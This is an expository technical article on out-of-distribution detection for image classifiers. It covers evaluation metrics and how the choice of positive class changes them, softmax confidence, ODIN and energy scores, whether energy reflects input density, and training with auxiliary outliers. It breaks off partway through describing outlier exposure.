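# Energy scores and confidence regularisation for out-of-distribution detection

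## The detection task and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. The task arises most often with classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none fits. A detector makes rejection possible by scoring each input and flagging those with scores that are unusual for familiar data. Two such scores, softmax confidence and energy, are computed from the classifier's outputs, and further training on examples of unfamiliar data can make both better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

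Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection: airplane, bird, truck and so on. Someone shows it a photograph of a house number from another collection, SVHN (Street View House Numbers). No answer is right. The network still computes ten real numbers, one per class, which are its logits. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

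$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $K = 10$. The ten probabilities sum to one, so for any picture at least one class receives a probability of 0.1 or more, and the classifier returns the most probable class. No combination of logits represents "none of these". The design assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

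The largest of the ten probabilities, called the softmax confidence or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is often lower for a house number than for a CIFAR-10 photograph, but not reliably. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) shows a house number on which a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 on a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph.

A detector turns such a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. With softmax confidence, it accepts an input whose confidence exceeds some value $\tau$ and flags the rest. The operator can choose $\tau$ using only familiar data, for example by computing the confidence of 10,000 held-out photographs of the ten classes and setting $\tau$ so that 9,500 of them pass. The other 500 are false alarms, which the operator tolerates in order to catch unfamiliar inputs. A flagged input might go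 to a human or trigger a cautious fallback, while an accepted one keeps the class the network gave it.

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found that giving the classifier an eleventh class for everything else was less effective than scoring the outputs of an ordinary classifier.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the classifier learned from, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. By this definition, a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD for a classifier that learned from sharp photographs. Most work on detection uses the term more narrowly, for inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The blurred photograph is not OOD in this sense, because it still shows a dog and a good classifier should label it correctly.

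*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, defines OOD formally. A distribution over inputs and labels is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every $\delta$ below one and every $\epsilon$ above zero, some region contains more than $\delta$ of the new distribution's probability and less than $\epsilon$ of the ID distribution's. In other words, the two distributions do not overlap. Researchers can't check this for photographs, whose densities are unknown, so in practice they go by class labels. This gives odd results when classes are closely related. For example, CIFAR-10 has a truck class, but the pickup truck class in the related CIFAR-100 dataset counts as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

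Zhang and colleagues also state the aim of detection formally, as minimising the "open space risk", which is the share of accepted inputs that are OOD, assuming OOD and in-distribution inputs arrive equally often. A detector that accepted only a few unmistakable airplanes and flagged everything else would have zero risk but be useless. A good measure therefore has to count both the OOD inputs that are accepted and the in-distribution inputs that are flagged.

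### The image collections and how to keep them apart

The same few collections recur throughout the literature.

| Collection | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes; 50,000 for training, 10,000 for testing | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | Same format and size, 100 other classes | ID, or test outliers for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | 32×32 photographs of house numbers, ten digit classes | Test outliers, sometimes ID |
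| Textures | Photographs of textures and surface patterns | Test outliers |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes in 365 categories | Test outliers |
| LSUN | Photographs of ten kinds of scene, either cropped or shrunk to 32×32 | Test outliers |
| iSUN | 8,925 scene photographs, shrunk to 32×32 | Test outliers |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 32×32 pictures gathered from the web | Auxiliary outliers |

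Test outliers are harder to detect when they closely resemble the ID data (near-OOD) than when they differ from it plainly (far-OOD). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 in the near group because it also shows single objects. They put SVHN, Textures and Places365 in the far group, so our house number is one of the easier cases.

Flaws in the test collections affect the scores. Some Places365 images contain objects from CIFAR-10 classes, and Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 of these images. They also excluded the resized version of LSUN because, they argued, resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. But the resized images are not easy for every detector. When Liu and colleagues set a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 52.15% of the resized LSUN images, compared with 30.80% of the cropped ones.

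A detection experiment can involve three datasets, and its result means little unless they are kept separate. The ID training data teaches the classifier its classes. Auxiliary outliers, which only some methods use, are unlabelled training examples from outside those classes, as in outlier exposure. Test outliers are used only at evaluation and represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier may meet in use. If the auxiliary outliers include the same kinds of thing as the test outliers, the experiment measures ordinary supervised classification rather than detection of unforeseen inputs.

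Hendrycks and colleagues drew their auxiliary outliers for CIFAR classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR collections. Because both CIFAR collections are subsets of Tiny Images, the remaining images may well include other pictures of the same kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues require stricter separation, with no category shared between auxiliary and test outliers.

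Test data can also leak through tuning. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) set aside 1,000 images from each test collection and used them to choose their detector's settings. They report that the choice of outliers for tuning seemed not to matter much. Zhang and colleagues still class the practice as an error that makes results look better than they should, with good reason, since a deployed system has no sample of its future outliers to tune on. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the problem by tuning on artificial outliers, such as ID photographs cut into sixteen patches and shuffled.

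### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Three measures dominate the field. A small invented example is enough to compute all of them. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier receives five photographs of its own classes and five house numbers, with these softmax confidences:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD |

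The detector does well apart from one photograph, perhaps a badly lit bird, with a confidence of only 0.50.

The measures use terms from binary classification, in which one of the two kinds of input is called "positive". The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector labels as positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it labels as positive. As the threshold moves across the scale, these two rates trace out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector ranks a random ID input and a random OOD input in the right order. The example has 25 such pairs. Each of the four confident photographs outranks all five house numbers, which makes 20 correct pairs, and the badly lit bird outranks one. The AUROC is therefore 21/25, or 84%, compared with 50% for random scores.

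AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are positive. One common way to compute the area is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each positive, and take the average. If the house numbers are the positives and the ranking starts at the low-confidence end, the precisions are 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, and their average is 81.0%.

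FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. With only five positives, reaching 95% means flagging all five. The threshold must rise to 0.95 to flag every house number, and the badly lit bird is then flagged too. That is one of the five negatives, so FPR95 is 20%.

### One name for two quantities

So far, we have treated the house numbers as the positive class. This choice is a convention, and papers differ on it. Hendrycks et al. and Zhang et al. treat OOD inputs as positive, just as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Liang et al. and Liu et al. treat ID inputs as positive.

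With ID as positive, FPR95 in the example answers a different question. The detector must now accept all five photographs, so the threshold drops to 0.50, and four of the five house numbers pass. FPR95 is 80%. Neither the classifier nor a single score has changed. In words:

- With OOD as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.
- With ID as positive, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs.

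FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive. Let $a$ be the share of ID inputs flagged at some threshold and $b$ the share of outliers flagged. With OOD as positive, the ROC curve plots $b$ against $a$, and FPR95 is the value of $a$ where $b = 0.95$. With ID as positive, the true positive rate is $1-a$ and the false positive rate is $1-b$, so FPR95 is the value of $1-b$ where $a = 0.05$. The two values come from different points on the same curve, so converting one into the other requires the curve. AUROC is the same under either choice, because exchanging the classes replaces each point $(a, b)$ with $(1-b, 1-a)$, which reflects the curve across the diagonal from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ and leaves the area under it unchanged.

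AUPR depends on which kind of input counts as positive. With ID as positive, the ten inputs above give precisions of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5/9, which average 91.1%, compared with 81.0% with OOD as positive. AUPR also depends on the base rate, the proportion in which the two kinds occur. Hendrycks and colleagues use one outlier to every five ID inputs. If we include each photograph in the example five times to match, the AUROC stays at 84% and both versions of FPR95 are unchanged, but AUPR falls from 81.0% to 52.1% with OOD as positive and rises from 91.1% to 97.2% with ID as positive. The base rate also changes the AUPR of a detector with random scores, which is about the share of positives in the test. Here that is 16.7% with OOD as positive and 83.3% with ID as positive.

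AUPR can differ widely depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class, even with nearly equal numbers of each, and Liang and colleagues sensibly report both versions. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested with softmax confidence on uniform-noise images, they report 88.1% with ID as positive and 73.1% with OOD as positive.

This affects how to read the literature. For example, Hendrycks et al. and Liu et al. ran what looks like the same test. Both applied plain softmax confidence to Wide Residual Networks, a common image architecture, with SVHN as the test outliers. Their CIFAR-10 networks have the same classification error, 5.16%. All figures are percentages.

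| ID data | Measure | Hendrycks and colleagues (OOD positive) | Liu and colleagues (ID positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 28.8 | 48.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 91.8 | 91.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUPR | 66.9 | 98.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 69.3 | 84.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 71.4 | 71.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUPR | 30.7 | 92.93 |

The AUROC figures agree to within a tenth of a point, but the second CIFAR-10 detector looks far worse on FPR95 and far better on AUPR. Since the AUROCs match so closely, the difference in convention probably accounts for most of both gaps. FPR95 and AUPR figures from the two papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

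AUROC figures can be compared between papers only if the test outliers are the same. The averages that come first in most results tables do not meet that condition. Hendrycks and colleagues average their CIFAR-10 results over eight kinds of outlier, three of them synthetic, while Liu and colleagues average over six collections of photographs.

Which version of FPR95 is better to report depends on what the operator controls. The version with ID as the positive class matches how people set thresholds in practice, using familiar data, and gives the share of outliers that the detector then accepts. The version with outliers as the positive class requires a threshold that catches 95% of them, which nobody can set without having those outliers. It gives the share of ID inputs falsely flagged at that detection rate, which may matter more where missing an outlier is dangerous.

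## Computing confidence and energy scores from a trained classifier

Post-hoc detection scores can be computed from a trained classifier's logits without changing its weights. Softmax confidence and energy are both post-hoc scores that use the same logits, but softmax confidence discards one number that energy keeps. The case for energy depends on whether that number helps to recognise unfamiliar inputs. All FPR95 figures below treat ID inputs as positive.

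### Softmax confidence as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed softmax confidence as a baseline score for detection. They trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, mixed familiar with unfamiliar test inputs, and ranked them by confidence. The AUROC for separating CIFAR images from pictures of scenes was 95% with a CIFAR-10 network and 91% with a CIFAR-100 network. Results on text varied more. A classifier trained on film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles reached only 61% when the unfamiliar words came from blogs, whose style was close to the newspaper's.

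The ranking of inputs by confidence is more reliable than the probabilities themselves. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence. The exponential in the softmax largely causes these inflated values. With ten classes, confidence is 0.94 when one logit exceeds each of the others by 5, and 0.99 when it exceeds them by 7.

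Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, and reached an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This link between confidence and correctness can cause false alarms in outlier detection. A familiar photograph that is hard to classify gets a low confidence, just as an outlier does, so a detector that flags low confidence will flag both. Still, the baseline showed that a detector can work from class probabilities alone, without a model of how common each input is, and Salehi and colleagues describe it as "nontrivial to surpass".

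### ODIN's temperature and input changes

Liang and colleagues compared the logits for a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog with those for an image from outside CIFAR-10. The dog photograph's highest logit was for dog, with the logit for cat slightly lower and the one for truck far lower. The other image also had one large logit, but its remaining nine were similar to one another. Softmax confidence depends mainly on the gap between the two largest logits, so the dog photograph gets a low score only because cats look like dogs.

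Their detector, ODIN (short for Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), makes two changes. It first divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is ordinary softmax confidence. ODIN typically uses a very large value, such as 1,000. All the exponents are then small, and the approximation $e^a \approx 1 + a$ gives

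$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ is the average of all $K$ logits. Every score lies close to $1/K$, but detection only needs their order, and the order now depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average.

Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck gives a dog photograph the logits (9, 8, -2, -3) and an outlier the logits (6, 1, 1, 1). Softmax confidence is 0.73 for the dog and 0.98 for the outlier, so the outlier wrongly scores higher. At temperature $T = 1000$ the scores are 0.2515 and 0.2509. The dog now scores slightly higher because its largest logit is 6 above its average, while the outlier's is only 3.75 above. Liang and colleagues found that raising the temperature helped on CIFAR-10, and that the gain levelled off above about 100.

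ODIN's second change is to the input. It computes how the log of the score responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

This change reverses a familiar attack on classifiers, which shifts pixels slightly to lower the probability of the true class. To first order, the log score rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, even when an ID image and an outlier start with the same score, so the change raises the scores of ID images more and widens the gap. If the step is too large, the first-order approximation no longer holds and the benefit is lost.

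The effect varied greatly with the network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class photograph collection, as the outliers, ODIN reduced the FPR95 of a DenseNet (a standard image architecture) from 34.7% to 4.3%, but that of a Wide Residual Network only from 38.9% to 23.4%. The tuning on test outliers described earlier also improved these figures. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, the original procedure tried 21 values of $\varepsilon$ for each outlier collection and chose a separate setting for each.

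### Energy and its link to softmax confidence

Liu and colleagues proposed a score that needs no such tuning. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x;T) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

and recommend $T = 1$, which gives $E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$. The name comes from physics, where the same expression is a free energy. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, so the classifier has already computed it.

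Because the exponential grows so fast, the largest logit dominates the sum. Negative energy lies between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\max} + \log K$, and for ten classes $\log K$ is only 2.3, so energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. Liu and colleagues expect familiar inputs to have large top logits and hence low energy. Their detector accepts an input if its energy is below a threshold. The operator sets this threshold on ID data, as for softmax confidence.

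Taking the logarithm of softmax confidence connects the two scores:

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)} = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit. Consider the logits (8, 1, 0) and (4, -3, -4), where the second set is the first with 4 subtracted from each logit. Softmax confidence is 0.9988 for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are -8.00 and -4.00, because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits.

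The house number in the previous section is an example of this from a real network. Its confidence was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Liu and colleagues report energies of -7.11 for the house number and -11.19 for the photograph. By the formula above, the largest logits must have been about 7.1 and 11.2, so the difference between them accounts for nearly all of the gap in energy.

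Liu and colleagues conclude that softmax confidence is a biased score. On familiar inputs, $f_{\max}$ tends to be high and $E$ tends to be low, so adding them cancels much of the signal. This explains the bias well if the tendency holds, but the tendency does not follow from the algebra. A network could just as well produce larger logits on outliers, in which case removing the overall level of the logits would help.

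For a given largest logit, an input with lower confidence has lower energy and so looks more familiar, because the energy formula can be rearranged as $-E = f_{\max} - \log(\text{confidence})$. The logits (8, 8, 0) have a confidence of 0.50 and an energy of -8.69, lower than the -8.00 of the clear-cut (8, 1, 0). This helps identify the dog that resembles a cat as familiar, since its energy in the example above is -9.31, against -6.02 for the outlier. It is less helpful to an operator who also wants to catch wrong answers on familiar inputs. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, notes that earlier research found many scores that beat softmax confidence on outliers to be worse at separating right from wrong predictions.

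Which score works best depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared softmax confidence, energy and the largest logit on several architectures. Softmax confidence had the lowest FPR95 on ResNet-50d, while energy had the lowest on MobileNetV3, where softmax confidence did much worse. The largest logit came second on both networks. Other large logits neither raise nor lower this score, which may be why it falls in between.

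### Whether energy measures the density of inputs

Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for energy, that it is "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Density is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. If energy tracked density, a threshold on energy would flag exactly the inputs that the training distribution rarely produces. Later work has taken up the claim. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), for instance, repeats it almost word for word.

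The argument starts from the fact that an energy function can define a density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the density sum to one. $Z$ cannot be computed for images, but it is not needed to rank them. Taking logarithms gives $-\log p(x) = E(x) + \log Z$, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defends using energy on the ground that $\log Z$ is the same for every input and so cannot affect the ranking.

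In this formula, $p(x)$ is the density that the network's logits define, so the formula would hold even for a network with random weights. Whether this density resembles that of the training data depends on how the network was trained, and two kinds of training differ sharply in this respect.

**Training for density.** Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, trained a classifier so that its logits describe both the labels and the inputs. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. It reads each logit as an unnormalised log density for an input together with a label, $p(x,y) = e^{f_y(x)}/Z$. Summing over the labels gives the density above, and dividing one by the other gives back the ordinary softmax. The training objective then splits into two parts:

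$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss of a classifier. The second lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images that are likely under the model. To find such images, the procedure starts from noise or earlier samples and repeatedly adjusts the pixels slightly to lower the energy, adding some random noise. The lowering and raising of energy balance when the model's samples have the same distribution as the data, which links energy to density.

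Training a joint energy-based model takes a lot of computation, because each update needs 20 rounds of nudging. Grathwohl and colleagues also report that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with different settings. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) still described the standard procedure as unstable and proposed a remedy. The model of Grathwohl and colleagues classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network.

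An ordinary classifier is trained only with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. Adding any number $c(x)$ to all the logits of an input leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged, but lowers the energy by $c(x)$. This number can differ for every input. For a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier, one could choose $c(x)$ so that house numbers have the lowest energy and airplanes the highest, without changing the loss. Cross-entropy therefore cannot by itself make energy match the density.

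Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out this freedom a year before Liu and colleagues' paper, and JEM deliberately uses it. Two later papers explicitly raise it as an objection. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) states as a theorem that energy need not reflect the negative log density, because multiplying $p(x)$ by any positive function of $x$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) says only that energy would "ideally" correspond to the density, and uses the same freedom to show that an optimal classifier can have any energy. The point about $\log Z$ does not answer this objection, because $\log Z$ is the same for all inputs, while the objection concerns a term that varies between inputs.

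Liu and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs overall, because it raises the logit of the true class, which dominates the energy. If so, gradient descent might still lead to a sensible energy even if the loss itself permits any value.

A small calculation shows how far this goes. Take one training example with true class $y$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, and let a gradient step of size $\eta$ act directly on its logits. The step raises the true logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_i$. Energy changes by $-p_i$ for each unit of change in logit $i$, so for a small step

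$$\Delta E \approx -\eta\left(p_y - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i^2\right)$$

The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The bracket is therefore zero or positive when the true class ranks first, and the energy can rise only when another class ranks higher. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the sum of squares is 0.665. The energy falls by $0.135\eta$ if the first class is the true one and rises by $0.515\eta$, almost four times as much, if the second class is.

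Late in training, the true class ranks first for nearly every training image, and most steps then lower the energy of those images or leave it almost unchanged. But a density estimate also requires higher energy where data are rare, and the loss has no term for such inputs. In a real network, all inputs share the same weights, so a step that lowers the energy of a truck image may also lower the energy of a house-number image.

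The same calculation shows that a gradient step does not change the average logit, which the loss leaves free, because the changes to the logits add up to zero. If the network's last layer is linear, the gradient of the loss also leaves the sum of the class weight vectors unchanged, while weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum towards zero. In a network trained this way, the average logit should therefore vary little from one input to another. Two inputs with equal confidence will then usually differ in energy because their logits spread out differently, and seldom because one set is a shifted copy of the other, as with (8, 1, 0) and (4, -3, -4). Energy in such a network mostly measures how far the top logits rise above a nearly fixed average, which is close to what ODIN measures at a high temperature. This may well be useful for detection, but it has no evident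 connection with density.

Some of the variation in energy may be unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) observes that certain classes consistently receive larger logits than others, even when the evidence in a particular input is no stronger. An outlier that the network assigns to one of these classes gets a low energy for that reason alone. To correct this, *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID data, before computing the energy.

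Comparing detectors gives another reason to doubt that density explains the results. All the models in this table were trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs in percent. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces, and Glow is a generative model with an exactly computable density.

| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Density | 5 | 55 | 57 |
| JEM | Density, from energy | 67 | 67 | 75 |
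| JEM | Softmax confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| Ordinary classifier (Grathwohl and colleagues) | Softmax confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary classifier (Liu and colleagues) | Energy | 91 | 87 | 78 |

The second and last rows use the same formula. JEM's training ties the energy to density, at least approximately, and its energy score detects house numbers with an AUROC of 67%. The ordinary classifier reaches 91%, although nothing in its training ties energy to density. The comparison isn't clean, because the networks differ in other ways and JEM's training is imperfect, but it suggests that energy works in ordinary classifiers for some reason other than density.

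Density may not be a good score to aim for. Glow's AUROC of 5% on SVHN means that it gave the house number the higher density in 95% of pairs. Grathwohl and colleagues mention one possible explanation, which is that in high-dimensional spaces a point can have a high density and still lie in a region so small that the distribution almost never produces it. When they instead scored images by how steeply JEM's density changes around them, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 67% to 83%.

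### How much energy helps without further training

Liu and colleagues tested both scores on Wide Residual Networks they had trained only to classify. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for softmax confidence and the second for energy.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 / 52.79 | 88.50 / 85.22 | 83.29 / 79.41 | 73.34 / 76.28 |
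| SVHN | 48.49 / 35.59 | 91.89 / 90.96 | 84.59 / 85.82 | 71.44 / 73.99 |
| Places365 | 59.48 / 40.14 | 88.20 / 89.89 | 82.84 / 80.56 | 73.78 / 75.44 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 / 8.26 | 95.65 / 98.35 | 66.54 / 35.32 | 83.79 / 93.53 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 / 27.58 | 91.37 / 94.24 | 82.42 / 79.47 | 75.38 / 79.23 |
| iSUN | 56.03 / 33.68 | 89.83 / 92.62 | 82.80 / 81.04 | 75.46 / 78.91 |
| Average | 51.04 / 33.01 | 90.90 / 91.88 | 80.41 / 73.60 | 75.53 / 79.56 |

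Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that energy cuts the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 points compared with softmax confidence. The average AUROC rises by only one point, and it falls on Textures and SVHN. The two metrics can disagree because FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold and AUROC covers all of them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, energy is clearly better at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Since its AUROC is still lower, it must be worse at some stricter thresholds, because some house numbers have lower energies than many CIFAR-10 photographs. An operator who can tolerate rejecting more than 5% of familiar inputs may find softmax confidence the better choice at those thresholds.

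With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, cropped LSUN images account for about three quarters of the average improvement in FPR95. Over the other five collections, the average falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, and FPR95 rises on SVHN. At these rates the detector accepts about four in five outliers, so it is of little use with either score. When the ID data were SVHN, which is easier to classify, the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83%.

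ODIN came close to energy in the same tests, with an average FPR95 of 35.71% on CIFAR-10 and 74.64% on CIFAR-100, as we would expect if both scores mainly reflect how far the largest logit is above a nearly constant average. Energy's practical advantage is that it has no settings to tune. The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and measures how far an input's internal features lie from the average features of each class. It did far better than both on CIFAR-100, at 54.04%, and slightly worse than energy on CIFAR-10, at 37.08%, but it needs tuning, sometimes with additional data.

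Temperature, which helps ODIN, hurts energy. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 and found that FPR95 went up as the temperature increased. They explain this by the more uniform predictions that a high temperature produces, but those are equally uniform in ODIN. An expansion of the formula for large $T$ shows the difference:

$$E(x;T) \approx -T\log K - \bar f(x)$$

At a high temperature, energy is approximately a constant minus the average logit, so it ranks inputs by their average logit, while ODIN ranks them by the largest logit minus the average. Energy therefore no longer captures how far the largest logit rises above the others, which distinguishes familiar inputs. It depends on the average, which classifier training does little to shape. At $T = 1$, the logits (8, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 3) have energies of -8.00 and -4.10. At $T = 1000$, their energies differ by less than 0.01.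 Liu and colleagues therefore leave $T$ at 1 and obtain their larger gains by training the energy directly on auxiliary outliers.

Many later post-hoc scores still use the logits but change what goes into them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ReAct clips unusually large activations in the network's last hidden layer, which outliers often trigger, while ASH removes most of the activations in that layer and in one version scales up the rest. In the implementations described in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), both ReAct and this version of ASH end by computing an energy score. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GAFD-CC*, compared several of these scores on a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. The average FPR95 over six outlier collections was 70.73% for softmax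 confidence, 65.02% for max logit (the largest logit), 64.80% for energy, 60.35% for ODIN and 44.13% for ReAct. Their own score, which combines energy with the network's internal features, reached 39.66%. On one collection, ImageNet-O, the FPR95 of softmax confidence, max logit and energy was 100%. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, examined 28 post-hoc scores and found that none was best everywhere and that several carry complementary information. *CORE* (2026) found scores based on logits alone to be the most consistent across network architectures, but they cannot catch an outlier that produces confident logits, as near-OOD images may do.

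## Training for low confidence on outliers

Post-hoc scores use a classifier's existing logits, but further training can change those logits. The simplest approach is to include some outliers in the training data and penalise confident predictions on them, in the hope that confidence will also fall on kinds of outlier not seen in training.

### Outliers from a generative network

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added such a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. Their loss is

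$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the classifier's output is from uniform. It is zero only when the classifier gives every class the same probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Nobody can collect every kind of outlier for this loss, and Lee and colleagues argue that those close to the ID data are the most useful. In their example, two classes form clusters in a plane, and 100 random points serve as outliers. When they drew the points from a square 100 units wide, the network remained confident in empty regions near the clusters. When they drew them from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only on the clusters, even when they tested it across the whole larger square.

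Lee and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce similar outliers for images. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to tell these from real ones, so the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues added the KL penalty to the generator's loss, which trains it to produce images that the discriminator accepts as real but the classifier labels with low confidence. A typical truck fails the second requirement and random noise fails the first, so the generator is pushed towards images at the edge of the ID data. Training alternates between updating the GAN and updating the classifier on the GAN's latest images. According to *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), $\beta$ controls how close to the edge the generated images lie.

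The table shows the percentage of outliers that a CIFAR-10 classifier detected when it accepted 95% of ID images. This equals 100% minus FPR95, with ID as the positive class.

| Outliers used in training | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| SVHN | 99.8 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| GAN images | 25.4 | 35.0 | 39.1 |

Training on house numbers improved the network's detection of house numbers but slightly worsened its detection of the other two collections. Training on the GAN images improved detection of all three. When Lee and colleagues swapped the roles, with SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the training outliers, detection of LSUN images rose from 46.3% to 100%. The choice of outliers matters a great deal, and a later section examines which properties make them useful.

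The GAN results warrant some caution because the CIFAR-10 classifier was only about 80% accurate and, before the extra training, its AUROC was below 50% on all three collections. Lee and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ and other settings on 1,000 images from each test collection, as in the ODIN experiments.

### The outlier exposure loss

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generated images with a large and varied collection of real ones. Their method, outlier exposure, works as follows:

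1. Train an ordinary classifier on the ID data, or take an existing one.
2. Draw a batch of labelled ID examples and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss on the ID batch.
4. Compute the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output on the outlier batch.
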